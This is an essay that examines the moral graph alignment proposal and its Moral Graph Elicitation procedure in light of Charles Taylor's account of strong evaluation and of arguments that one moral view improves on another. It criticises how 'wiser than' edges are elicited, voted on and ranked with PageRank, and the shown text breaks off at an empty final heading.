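# Charles Taylor's best-account principle and the "wiser than" edges of the moral graph

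## What the moral graph is and where Taylor enters it

The moral graph is a proposed alignment target, meaning a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training an AI model. It is a network of human values in which each link, or edge, points from one value to another that people judge wiser in a given kind of situation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out the idea and a procedure for building such a graph from interviews and votes, which they named Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). They wrote for the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, and tried the procedure on a representative sample of 500 Americans.

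Part of the theory behind the graph comes from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. He has long argued that people judge their own desires as worthy or unworthy, and that an account of human life modelled on natural science cannot leave this out.

The graph's debt to Taylor matters because "wiser than" is a strong claim to attach to a link in a dataset. Taylor held that people can sometimes show that one moral view is better than its rival, because moving from the rival to it removes an error. The graph's edges have more authority than a poll if they record moves of this kind, but not otherwise.

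### Why not take a vote?

Much alignment research aims at systems that do what their operator wants, which Klingefjord and colleagues think is not enough. A model might faithfully serve one political party and still, under pressure from rival campaigns, produce persuasion so effective that it damages everyone's ability to think about politics. They therefore want to align models with human values, and they divide the work into eliciting values from people, reconciling those values, and training a model on the result. Their paper covers the first two steps and leaves training for later.

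Reconciling people's values is difficult because people disagree and the model needs one target. Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting on values, averaging them, and looking for "bridging" values that very different people share, because each method discards two kinds of information. The first is context. Some disagreement about values arises only because people lead different lives, one single in a city, another in a small town with a family of twelve, and an average loses the knowledge of which value is useful where. The second is moral learning. People's values improve as they meet new circumstances and notice what they had overlooked, so a tally of present opinion would settle on what Klingefjord and colleagues call "the fat middle of wisdom". They also think markets and bargaining don't help much, because those methods broker deals among a few parties at a time.

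They also object to the kind of statement people are asked to vote on. In Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the statements with shared support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". These are selected examples, but they illustrate how two people can vote for the same sentence and mean quite different things by it.

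The alternative is modeled on Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared structure instead of adding up separate ballots. The structure has to record how the contributions fit together. Klingefjord and colleagues allow values to fit together in three ways. Two values may suit different contexts, one value may correct an error or omission in another, or one may show how to balance two others, for instance by making clear when honesty should come before tact.

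Formally, a moral graph is a collection *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*). *S* contains scenarios in which it is unclear how a model should behave, such as a difficult question from a user. *C* contains contexts, which a language model writes as short descriptions of what is morally relevant in a scenario ("when advising someone in distress"). *U* is the set of participants, *V* the set of values and *E* the set of edges. MGE is a function that takes scenarios and participants (*S*, *U*) and returns contexts, values and edges (*C*, *V*, *E*). Because every edge belongs to a context, a judgement that curiosity is wiser to encourage than discipline when a child lacks motivation implies nothing about other contexts, such as road safety.

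### From a slogan to a values card

The nodes of the graph are values cards. A values card is a short written record of what a person attends to when choosing by one of their values. Each item on the card is an attentional policy, which is a criterion the person looks for. The format draws on research that treats a decision as a series of smaller decisions, in which the person keeps or drops options by some criterion. On this view, we can learn someone's criteria by following what they attend to.

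Honesty shows why the cards need this much detail. One card, "Epistemic Humility", lists doubts about a claim that come from the limits of one's methods. "Honest Exchange" lists precise phrasings that leave less room for misunderstanding. "Embodied Authenticity" lists bodily sensations that indicate whether the speaker fully endorses the words. Three people who all say they value honesty would end up with three different values. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk about the same work, the speaker tells the audience to ignore a card's title and description, which a model generates, and look at the list of policies. Likewise, two cards count as the same value only if they have a similar level of detail and a person instructed to follow one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as a person following the other.

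Hardly anyone describes their values like this unprompted, so Klingefjord and colleagues built an interviewer on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Participants chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. They then said what the reply should take into account. The chatbot usually began by asking what they pay attention to when they choose by the value they had in mind. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If that failed, it could ask for a story from their own life, or ask whom they admire and what that person would notice. After a check that the policies mattered to the participant for more than practical reasons, a further prompt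 turned them into a card, which the participant could edit. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

In one published transcript, the participant first answers the abortion question by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want, which is about as far from an attentional policy as an answer can be. Asked about a difficult decision of their own, the participant recalls thinking they were pregnant at college and says they would have had an abortion. Looking back, they mention how scared they were, how little they considered other people's feelings or the full outcome, and how reading the Bible now gives them confidence. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", lists what ChatGPT should attend to: situations where the user's religious beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those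 beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

The interview got past the slogan, but it is less clear whether the card captures what lay behind it. The card omits the fear and the neglected feelings of others, and the participant never used its phrase "loyalty and blessing". (The software sometimes offers a participant an existing card that it classifies as expressing the same value, which may explain the wording.) The participant accepted the card, but only for fellow Christians, and objected twice to encouraging anyone in another faith. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users. Yet the value went into the common graph, in a branch about religion, and its text refers to "the user's religious beliefs" without limiting them to Christianity. A later participant who compares this card with another sees the general version, and any edge they vote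 for attaches to that version.

### Strong evaluation and "not merely instrumental"

Klingefjord and colleagues first define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They explicitly attribute this definition to Taylor, crediting his 1977 essay "What Is Human Agency?" They give the example of choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. You look for a place that is open and that allows the intimacy you value in the friendship. Only intimacy counts as a value here, because it has to do with what you care about, while being open is just a condition for getting dinner.

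Taylor draws the line in a different place. He uses the term "strong evaluation" for judging desires or options as worthy or unworthy, rather than just more or less wanted. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), he explains the distinction with his plan to have a strawberry ice cream cone after lunch. If he stops wanting the ice cream, the goal no longer has a claim on him, and nobody thinks the worse of him. But if a person stopped caring about a strongly evaluated goal, such as saving a child from drowning, that would show them to be "insensitive or brutish or morally perverse".

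The idea goes back to Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976), the earlier version of the essay that the definition cites. In weak evaluation, being desired is enough to make something good, and a person gives up one desire only because it happens to conflict with another. In strong evaluation, a person may reject a desire as base even when it doesn't conflict with anything else they want. Strong evaluation also relies on contrasts, since nobody understands courage without some idea of cowardice. The same struggle can be described in either way. A man who overeats may see his problem as a matter of dignity and degradation, or he may come to see it as a matter of cholesterol and being able to climb the stairs, a description that no longer uses the language of worth.

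By itself, "not merely instrumental" is a looser criterion than strong evaluation. Someone who chooses strawberry for the taste wants the taste for its own sake, so it satisfies the definition, yet it is Taylor's own example of a goal with no special claim on anybody. *Responsibility for Self* gives similar cases. A person deciding whether to eat now or swim first, or whether to take a holiday in the north or the south, may be weighing pleasures they want for their own sake, and is still what Taylor calls a "simple weigher".

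Klingefjord and colleagues qualify the phrase by explaining that a value must connect the choice to something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". Later they require attentional policies to be constitutive, meaning that the person considers attending to them part of living well. When they define a meaningful choice, they describe its options as higher and lower, virtuous and vicious, noble or base. This list follows Taylor's 1976 wording almost item by item, though they do not cite him there. With these qualifications, the ice cream example no longer fits, at least for most people.

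Anything a person sincerely cherishes remains admissible. This includes matters of style or beauty, but Taylor admits them too, so their inclusion is no objection. In *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Meijer (2018) discusses the philosopher Owen Flanagan's complaint that a person convinced of the superiority of their fashion or social class would count as a strong evaluator. Meijer answers that Taylor intends the breadth, but that people see a strongly valued good as higher, and as something they ought to desire even if they do not. Meijer quotes *Sources of the Self* (1989), where Taylor writes that the standards involved "stand independent of" our desires, inclinations and choices.

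Under the definition behind the values cards, the person's own attitude decides whether a criterion qualifies, but Taylor holds that this attitude can be mistaken. The chatbot doesn't ask, in any of its four lines of questioning, whether participants would think less of themselves for losing the value. The question about someone they admire comes closest, but the chatbot keeps it for people who cannot think of a story of their own. Taylor was uneasy even with the word "value". He wrote in 1976 that it suggests our values are our own creations and rest in the end on a choice made for no reason. Meijer reports that by 1994 Taylor regarded "evaluation" as a mistake for a similar reason.

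The difference matters for the edges because a change of taste, such as from strawberry to vanilla, does not correct an error. If some cards record only tastes that their owners cherish, people can still vote that one is wiser than another, but their votes would not identify the correction of an error. The looser definition does not make such cards common, and cards about advising a frightened girl are unlikely to be mere matters of taste. But it does mean that the card format cannot guarantee the kind of material to which Taylor's reasoning applies.

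*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, draws the boundary more tightly. It calls for models of value that separate values from tastes, passing fads and addictions, and it describes the cards as resting on the view that values are criteria "constitutive of living well". Taylor would agree about addiction, since he remarks in the 1989 essay that being hopelessly addicted to smoking would not show that he ought to smoke. But Edelman and colleagues identify legitimate values as the things most people would recognise as such, and general recognition is still not the independent standard Taylor has in mind.

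### Which Taylor the paper cites

Klingefjord and colleagues draw on three of Taylor's works. Their definition of a value and their picture of values as a language for evaluating options come from the 1977 essay. They take the term "epistemic gain" from *Sources of the Self* and apply it to a move from one value to another that repairs an error or omission. They cite the book again when they define "wiser", for the case in which a new value clarifies what was really important about the old one. They cite *Philosophical Arguments* (1995) in support of their claim that moral learning can consist of locally justified transitions, steps that people can defend one at a time without a final principle such as maximising pleasure.

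That last citation is to a whole volume, with no page or chapter. The relevant essay in it is "Explanation and Practical Reason", which circulated as a working paper in 1989 and which Meijer cites from the 1995 collection. In it, Taylor argues for judging transitions directly. He also uses the words "epistemic gain" there, for the step by which people come to see their own culture as one among many.

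Taylor's best-account principle holds that people should accept the terms that make best sense of their lives, after criticism, until they find better ones. The moral graph paper's definitions don't use this principle. In "Explanation and Practical Reason", the phrase "best account" is part of a quotation from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. The moral graph borrows the narrower idea that a single step can be a gain. Edelman and colleagues describe the influence similarly in 2025. They name Taylor and the philosopher Ruth Chang as the inspiration for MGE, and count a value as an improvement if, for example, it addresses "an error or omission" in its predecessor. Chang contributed the idea of a "more comprehensive value" that balances two others, so an edge that rests on balancing draws more on her work than on Taylor's.

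Klingefjord and colleagues make one addition to what they borrow from Taylor, an appeal to what onlookers would think. When they explain how one value can correct another, they describe the correction as one where "many people would consider" the person who made the move to have learned something. In Taylor's essay, a step can count as a gain because of what it consists in, such as clearing up a confusion, whether or not many people would agree.

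## How Taylor argues that one moral view improves on another

In "Explanation and Practical Reason", Taylor argues against the belief, which he thought most beginners in philosophy would profess, that nobody can settle a moral disagreement by reason, so each of us has to go with whichever values feel best. The dispute over abortion seems to support this belief. Some people find it obvious that a foetus is not a person, others find it obvious that it is a living human being, and neither group can argue the other out of its starting point. Taylor thinks such disputes look hopeless because people misunderstand what a moral argument has to achieve.

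### Starting from what the other person holds

Taylor prefers moral arguments that start from what a particular person already accepts, or at least could not lucidly reject. He calls these ad hominem arguments, though the phrase usually names the fallacy of attacking a speaker instead of a claim. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that moral arguments must be apodeictic, meaning that they must prove a position from facts or principles that anyone has to accept. An apodeictic argument cannot persuade an opponent who rejects its first principle wholeheartedly and with a clear head.

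His test case is the Nazis. If showing them wrong meant proving from scratch that killing innocent people is wrong, the prospects would be poor. But he observes that Nazi apologists never attacked the ban on killing head-on. They pleaded for exceptions, for instance that their victims were not really of the same species or had committed terrible crimes. They therefore relied on some version of the ban themselves, and a critic can take the exceptions apart. (Taylor does not expect this to stop a Nazi. He claims only that a good argument can show that such people are wrong, even if they won't listen to it.)

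Taylor finds the same strategy, badly carried out, in John Stuart Mill. Mill held that nobody can prove an ultimate end such as happiness, but that people may come to accept it once they see that they already pursue it. Taylor objects that whatever people desire, it may not be true that they ought to desire it. Mill needed to show that people's judgements of worth, their strong evaluations, all depend on happiness once people have cleared up their confusions about those judgements.

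### Why the demand for criteria leads to scepticism

Taylor reports that in any discussion of moral disputes, a student soon asks for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must acknowledge, however clear-headed they are, and that suffice to prove one side right. In a deep dispute nothing meets both demands, because the considerations that both sides recognise are too weak to decide it. Anyone who thinks that rational argument needs criteria will conclude that such disputes can't be argued rationally.

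The same reasoning would cast doubt on progress in science. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that successive scientific outlooks are incommensurable, meaning that their concepts do not translate into each other and their supporters disagree even about what counts as a test. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend concluded that "anything goes". Taylor takes his answer from Alasdair MacIntyre's 1977 essay on epistemological crises. We are more confident that Galileo improved on Aristotelian physics than we are in any theory of reasoning that implies he didn't, so we should revise the theory.

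MacIntyre proposed comparing two views by looking at the move from one to the other. Sometimes we can convincingly describe the move from the old theory to the new one as a gain in understanding, but nobody can do the same for the move back. Taylor applies this asymmetry to morals.

### Three ways to show that a step is a gain

Taylor describes three forms of argument. In the first, which is closest to ordinary proof, the new view explains the old view's difficulties. Aristotelian physicists held that nothing moves without a mover, so they could not say what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Philosophers at Padua and elsewhere looked in vain for something that kept pushing it. Galileo and his successors dropped the assumption that continued motion needs explaining, so they did not need to find a mover.

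Taylor thinks Galileo's theory of motion was convincing partly because anyone who adopted it could see why the Aristotelians got stuck where they did and resorted to makeshifts. Comparing the two theories only by counting the facts each explains leaves this out. The argument still relies on criteria of a sort, since the Aristotelians themselves knew they had a problem with projectiles. Taylor gives no moral example of this form of argument.

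An old view may also fail because its defenders cannot explain the new view's success. The broader change from ancient to modern science is an example, though it is harder to judge because the two sides wanted different things from an explanation. For Plato, Aristotle and their heirs, understanding the world meant grasping a meaningful order and finding one's proper place in it. Modern scientists want to understand the world as a garage mechanic understands an engine. A defender of the old science could therefore dismiss technology as irrelevant and add that technological civilisation has done rather badly at living in harmony with the world. Taylor says that the gods on Olympus, judging the dispute before any results came in, would have had to call it a draw.

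The old science implied that practical tinkering would never achieve much, because material things embody their ideal forms only approximately. Modern scientists then produced a large and exact body of knowledge, and gained enormous practical power with it. Defenders of the old view could not explain this success, while modern scientists had no comparable difficulty explaining their predecessors. Taylor thinks the defenders could not dismiss this success either, because everyone implicitly recognises a link between understanding something and being able to deal with it.

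Taylor's moral example is the change in attitudes to cruel punishment. Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* opens with the torture and execution of a parricide in the mid-eighteenth century, a spectacle few parents today would take their children to see. Taylor argues that people at the time did not think pain irrelevant, but thought that something else outweighed it. They saw society as a mirror of a meaningful cosmos, so punishment had to undo the evil of the crime, and a horrible crime called for a horrible punishment. Once people give up that picture of the cosmos, the reason against inflicting pain remains and nothing outweighs it. Taylor acknowledges that this argument is only as good as the case for giving up the cosmology. He also accepts that modern people have other reasons for shrinking from cruelty, some perhaps sinister.

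Both of these arguments rely on something that the losing side has to acknowledge, either its own difficulties or its rival's success. Taylor's remaining form does without this. It shows directly that a step is a gain, because the step consists in removing a contradiction, clearing up a confusion or taking in a relevant factor that the person had ignored. He gives three examples:

- He walks into a classroom and seems to see something very odd. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes and looks again, and there really is a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. (He supposes that someone is playing a practical joke.)
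- Joe doesn't know whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that love and resentment exclude each other. When he sees that they are compatible, he realises that he certainly loves her.
- Pete screams at his parents, lords it over his younger siblings and feels cheated. He comes to see that he had been assuming, without ever putting it into words, that the eldest is owed more. He would never have subscribed to such a principle, and once he recognises it he drops it and changes his view of what members of a family owe each other.

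These examples reverse the usual order of justification. Ordinarily we compare two views and then judge the step between them. If Y is true and X is false, or Y is twice as probable as X, then moving from X to Y is a gain. Here we trust Y more than X because we know what kind of step led from X to Y. In the elephant example, "maybe a pink elephant, maybe not" is far more probable than "definitely a pink elephant", yet Taylor trusts his second look because he knows how to take a better look at things.

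The elephant example is also a more favourable case than the other two. We have all checked second looks against touch and what other people see, so we have good reason to trust them. Nobody has a comparable record of checking second thoughts about love or resentment.

Taylor acknowledges that his examples might not be arguments at all, since they concern changes within one person and often involve a confidence that the person can't put into words. He answers that a friend could offer Joe this reading of his feelings, and a social worker could do the same for Pete. If they accept it, they make the change. He believes this is the most common form of practical reasoning.

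### Four conditions for calling a step a gain

Taylor does not draw up a checklist, but his essay supplies four conditions that a reader can apply to any claim that moving from view X to view Y is a gain:

1. Someone can identify the error-reducing move, by naming the contradiction, the confusion or the neglected factor and saying how the step dealt with it.
2. Nobody can tell an equally plausible story in which a person gets from Y to X by correcting an error.
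3. The person who held X accepts this diagnosis, or could not reject it with a clear head.
4. The claim is only that Y is better than X. Nothing follows about whether Y is right, or about how either compares with some other view.

The condition about the reverse story comes from MacIntyre's asymmetry. Taylor does not repeat it when he discusses error-reducing moves, perhaps because he thinks a genuine correction works in only one direction. It is still needed, because it is easy to claim that someone has made an error. An eldest son who always gives way at home might come to see that he had mistaken a fear of quarrels for fairness, and that he is owed more than he gets. His story is about as plausible as Pete's but leads to the opposite conclusion. Pete's change of view may still be an improvement, given the confusion in his thinking, but it doesn't show that giving way is generally the better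 view.

The condition about acceptance can be read loosely, as requiring that the other person cannot lucidly repudiate the point, or strictly, as requiring that they actually agree. Taylor usually words it the first way, which lets an arguer attribute any refusal to a lack of lucidity. Actual agreement is easier to check, but people also agree out of politeness or fatigue.

Taylor is explicit that an argument for moving from one moral view to another supports only a modest claim. It can show people who hold view X that they would do better with view Y, which is "less false", but it gives people who hold other views no reason to adopt Y. Someone may also later find a view Z that improves on Y. By contrast, a physicist who proves that gravity weakens with the square of the distance rules out every other exponent at once.

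### The best-account principle

Taylor states the best-account principle in *Sources of the Self*, which appeared in the same year as the working paper. According to Burleigh's *Ethics in a Realistic Spirit* (2025), the principle favours the account that makes most sense "across the whole range of both explanatory and life uses". The life uses include deliberating and deciding, so a theory that explains my conduct from the outside fails in part if I have to forget it whenever I make a choice. Taylor argues that nobody can deliberate without judging some things worthier than others, and that our best account will therefore contain such judgements. He sees no good grounds for doubting that the goods they refer to are real.

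The essay contains much of this reasoning without using the name. In it, Taylor asks what could override the view of the world implicit in our best attempts to understand ourselves, and he denies that a theory of knowledge drawn from natural science may do so in advance. In the passage Taylor quotes, MacIntyre holds that nobody can claim to possess the truth, and that the most we can claim for a view is that it is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far". He adds that our ideas about what makes an account the best will also change.

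Taylor's best-account principle concerns which account to accept, and he uses arguments about transitions to judge whether one account is better than another. He connects the two in a passage of *Sources of the Self* that Renahan (2013) places at the head of a chapter in *From Authenticity to Accountability*. Taylor writes that the most reliable moral view is built on the intuitions we hold most firmly, provided that they have "successfully met the challenge of proposed transitions away from them". That is, the view must have survived attempts to show that people would gain by leaving it. Calling it the best is a much larger claim than any single transition supports, because that would require comparing it with every available rival.

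### What makes sense need not be real

Human beings may be unable to do without judgements of worth, and those judgements may still be about nothing. The German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat raised an early version of this objection. As Burleigh recounts, he granted that our sense of who we are depends on strong evaluation, but saw no way for Taylor to show that any particular evaluation is objectively valid. Bernard Williams admired Taylor's description of moral experience, but complained that from that description he "very rapidly moves uphill, metaphysically speaking".

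Taylor replies that his critics assume what they need to prove. Anyone who dismisses our best self-understanding because the universe of physics contains no worth has already decided that human life must be explained on the model of natural science. Taylor would rather see which explanations work. His reply shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that an indispensable way of thinking is true.

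Burleigh develops another reply from the philosopher John McDowell, who compares values with colours. We cannot explain what brown is without mentioning how things look to us, yet a table doesn't stop being brown when everyone leaves the room. In the same way, a value could depend on human sensibility for its meaning and still be there for people to notice or miss. Burleigh uses the comparison to answer Ruth Abbey, a commentator on Taylor, who asks what happens to a good once nobody values it any more. If people could no longer tell shades of red apart, the word "crimson" would drop out of use, but it would be misleading to say crimson had disappeared.

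The analogy with colour shows that something can depend on us without being an illusion. It is less useful for showing which goods are real, because people with normal consciences disagree about what is good much more than people with normal sight disagree about colours. Taylor finds McDowell's realism too thin, especially for a source of value such as God.

Whether values are projections matters less, however, for judging a single transition. Even someone who thinks they are can agree that Joe removed a confusion. But Taylor counts Pete's change as growth in moral insight, whereas a sceptic will say only that Pete's attitudes now fit together better. The description of the step doesn't show which of them is right.

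### Conservatism and self-deception

An argument that starts from what people already believe seems likely to leave those beliefs unchanged. Taylor knows this complaint from Mill, who accused intuitionist moralists of freezing their principles forever. Taylor calls it one of the great attractions of utilitarianism.

Taylor argues that people are committed to more than they can state, and that working out these commitments can lead a long way from current practice. He takes the position of women as an example. Once people can imagine equal respect for every human being, he argues, it seems right to them at first sight, because it develops a sense of human importance that exists in some form everywhere. Opponents of equality then have to answer "yes, but unfortunately" and claim that women are less able or that the order of things requires different roles. People can test these claims, and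 they refuted the one about ability in practice. Taylor does not claim that argument alone changed the status of women, only that the opponents' position became harder and harder to defend.

The example shows that radical conclusions can follow from beliefs both sides already share. It is less useful to a reformer whose audience holds no beliefs that support the cause. Taylor accepts that in many societies equal respect is "literally unimaginable", and that making it imaginable may take more than argument.

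Self-deception is a more serious threat to the error-reducing move, because that move depends so much on how people read themselves. Renahan objects that Taylor's best account presupposes "a genre of clairvoyance" in the person doing the reading. He also finds Taylor's moral agent too absorbed in being authentic and, following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, wants to replace that focus with accountability to other people.

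Pete's story strengthens the objection more than Taylor seems to notice. Pete's parents told the social worker that he felt cheated of his rights, and Pete later adopted their description. A boy would give this description whether he had seen through a confusion or his family had worn him down, and things would be calmer at home in either case.

Taylor can answer that a step is a gain if it actually removes a confusion, however it feels. He introduces the idea with a supposition ("Say we knew"), but his examples rely heavily on the person's own confidence. Burleigh points to a slower safeguard. Any best account may be replaced by a better one that shows its commitments to be projections, and people find out whether an account makes sense partly by trying to live by it. Self-deception can therefore be discovered eventually, though perhaps not when someone is deciding whether to trust a particular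 step. The best protection then is for other people to ask exactly what the error was and whether they could tell the story in reverse.

### Cultures that share too little

Ad hominem argument needs common ground, and Taylor concedes that very different cultures may not have enough of it. When they don't, he says, practical reason is "certainly powerless". His example is Aztec human sacrifice. We barely understand its place in the Aztecs' lives, and Cortés concluded that they worshipped the devil.

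Still, Taylor thinks people give up too early on arguing over moral disagreements. Sometimes one side can develop an insight that the other already has in a marginal form, or challenge the beliefs about the cosmos that make a practice seem necessary. He considers Berber tribesmen for whom family honour may require killing a kinswoman. If they treat honour as ultimate and attribute foreign ideas of it to depravity, there is nothing to discuss. But if they notice that honour means different things elsewhere, and that it must be reconciled with the demands of God, they can start to ask what true honour is.

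Taylor returned to the problem in *Retrieving Realism* (2015), written with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. They defend a pluralism in which gold might be essentially the element with atomic number 79 and also, if the ancient Egyptians were right, essentially sacred. Lowney, in *Robust Moral Realism*, objects that resorting to this sort of pluralism too soon in ethics brings back relativism, since my values and yours may then be equally real. He thinks we should presume that we are all looking for one moral truth, though he admits that this risks dogmatism.

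In 1989 Taylor wrote that nothing guarantees in advance that relativism is false, so people have to try the arguments in each case and see. For some pairs of moral views, then, there may be no answer as to which improves on the other.

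## How "wiser than" judgements are collected and ranked

In the moral graph paper, Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" as follows. A person considers value *a* wiser than value *b* in some context if, once they have learned to choose by *a*, they no longer need to choose by *b* there. The definition also requires a reason, such as that *a* clarified what was really important about *b*, or balanced it adequately with other important values.

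The definition needs the reason because people can stop needing a value without becoming wiser. A manager who used to choose by loyalty to the team and now chooses by the quarterly figures may no longer feel any need for loyalty, but few people would call that wisdom. To count as wiser, the new value has to keep what was important in the old one.

Clarifying comes from Taylor and resembles what happens to Joe when he stops confusing resentment with a lack of love. Balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who asks in *All Things Considered* (2004) how people weigh considerations that have little in common. On her lunch menu, the grilled cheese sandwich is cheapest, the broccoli medley is healthiest and the steak frites taste best, yet a diner may judge that the broccoli is best all things considered. Something must determine how much health counts against cost and taste.

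Chang's answer is a "more comprehensive value", which has the competing values as its parts and fixes their relative importance. Sometimes this value has a familiar name, such as philosophical talent when a committee weighs one philosopher's originality against another's historical sensitivity. The value that joins cost, health and taste has no name, but Chang thinks this is an accident of language, since people recognised sexual harassment before they had a term for it. She offers the view as one to take seriously, and *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes her case for it. The moral graph needs some cards that show how to balance others, but it does not need every such judgement to depend on a more comprehensive value.

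Balancing and correcting an error overlap only in part, and an edge in the graph does not show whether balancing also corrected an error. A diner who starts to consider a cost they had forgotten has noticed a neglected factor, which Taylor counts as reducing error. A diner who already knew the prices and now gives them more weight may have improved, but it is harder to say what the mistake was.

### Choosing which values to compare

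Votes can build up only if people vote on the same cards, so the software first merges duplicates. It keeps a pool of standard cards, which starts empty. When an interview produces a new card, the software uses embeddings to find cards in the pool with similar meanings, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. For two cards to match, each card's author should feel that the other card fully captures what they care about, and should regard any remaining difference as an oversight. If the model finds no match, the new card joins the pool. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their merged card, and that the trial ended with 85 values.

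Even 85 values make 3,570 pairs, but the trial could collect at most 1,500 judgements, three from each of 500 participants. A language model therefore grouped values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other, and participants judged pairs drawn from these groups. Most pairs were never shown to anyone, which is usually why the graph has no edge between two values.

### Discipline, curiosity and family life

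Before participants judge a pair of cards, they read a transition story, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to the other. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know whether one value clarifies or balances another, and they feared that without a story participants would just report their preferences. Their approach draws partly on deliberative democracy, where people hear reasons before they vote.

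The model builds each story by answering three questions:

1. What is the shared meaningful thing that both values are really about?
2. What did the person come to see about the first value, once they had identified the shared thing?
3. How does each relevant attentional policy on the old card change?

The paper's worked example is about the parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and its context is "When motivation is an issue". The "Inspiring Discipline" card lists examples of discipline, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it and the sense of achievement it brings. The "Igniting Curiosity" card lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide a person towards their passions.

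GPT-4 classified both values as fundamentally about achievement and personal growth. The person came to see that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. The policies then changed to match. Inspiring examples could now include curious people, guidance towards a person's passions replaced strategies for discipline, and achievement felt more fulfilling when it came from following an interest.

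In the finished story, the narrator has always pushed through routines and often ends up exhausted and uninspired. A chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy research that the narrator doesn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom, so the graph has an edge from discipline to curiosity.

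It is less clear that the narrator has corrected an error of the kind Taylor describes. In the story, discipline and curiosity are two ways of producing achievement, and one works better. That is a discovery about means, but the paper defines values as criteria that are not merely instrumental. The discovery could be tested by watching children do homework, but the story doesn't describe any children. To resemble Pete's change of heart, the story would need a parent who realises, for example, that they had been mistaking obedience for achievement.

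A third card in the same scenario, about fostering a healthy family environment, has no such link with curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move from curiosity to family life a "shift in focus", because the person has decided that another fundamental good is meaningful to them. Participants agreed that neither value was better, and no balancing value had emerged to show when each applies.

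The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how broadly one describes the good. Curiosity and a healthy family could both be about helping a child flourish, and if so, the move might count as a gain. Achievement and growth are hardly narrower goods than that. Because the model's first task is to find something the two values share, the result depends heavily on whether the earlier grouping separates values that have only a vague good in common.

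### From answers to edges

Each participant reads three stories, which the software picks for their similarity to the participant's own value. The two cards appear beside each story, and the participant answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in the story became wiser. An edge is added to the graph if a majority answers yes, which must mean a majority of those who saw that pair.

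*OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier account of the same trial, describes "wiser" as a proxy for "more comprehensive" and sets a stricter rule for accepting edges. In this account, participants could answer that the move was an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a change to an unrelated or parallel concern, or that they were unsure. An edge failed if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were scattered across the four options (high entropy).

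Suppose fifteen people judge a story, and eight say yes and seven say no. Under a simple majority rule, the edge is created. Under the stricter rule it would probably fail, because seven people who think the person became less wise are surely a substantial minority. Fifteen is a realistic number because the finished graph had 100 edges and there were 1,500 possible answers, so each edge can rest on at most fifteen answers on average.

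The fourth answer, a parallel concern, also helps with the parenting example. If participants can answer only yes, no or not sure, a "no" may mean that the person got worse or that they moved on to something else. The fourth answer lets participants record the move from curiosity to family life as a shift in focus rather than a step down.

According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's trial report, 71 possible edges had enough votes to consider, and only two of them failed because people disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper's higher total of 100 may reflect a looser rule. In either version, disagreement about direction was rare among the pairs the software selected.

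### Ranking values that nobody compared

A context may contain many values, so Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank to choose which one a model should apply when replying to a user. PageRank was devised to rank web pages. It gives a page a higher score if other pages link to it, especially if those pages have high scores themselves. In the moral graph, values take the place of pages, and each edge counts as a link to the wiser value.

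In an invented example, participants have judged A wiser than B, D wiser than A and, separately in the same context, F wiser than E. Each value scores 0.15 plus 0.85 times the total score of the values that point to it. In full PageRank, a value with several outgoing links divides its score among them, but no value here has more than one.

| Value | Value pointing to it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
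| B | none | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A | B | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 | 0.28 |
| D | A | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 | 0.39 |
| E | none | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F | E | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 | 0.28 |

D outranks F, though each has one direct vote and no participant compared the two. D's lead comes entirely from B, the value at the bottom of D's chain. If no participant had thought of B, A would score 0.15 and D would drop to 0.28, level with F. A value can therefore rise in the ranking because someone contributed a poor version of it.

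On Taylor's account, this step is unsupported because an argument about a transition compares only the two views it connects. An argument for moving from A to D gives no reason to prefer D to F. In the parenting scenario, a long chain of improvements on discipline would raise curiosity in the ranking but would not show that curiosity is wiser than a healthy family life.

The consequences can be large, because one way to train a model on the graph is to retrieve only the top value for each context and rate replies by how well they follow it. A value that leads by 0.39 to 0.28 would then be the only one used. Developers could instead keep D and F as joint winners, since the edges don't place either above the other.

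### The case for transitive votes

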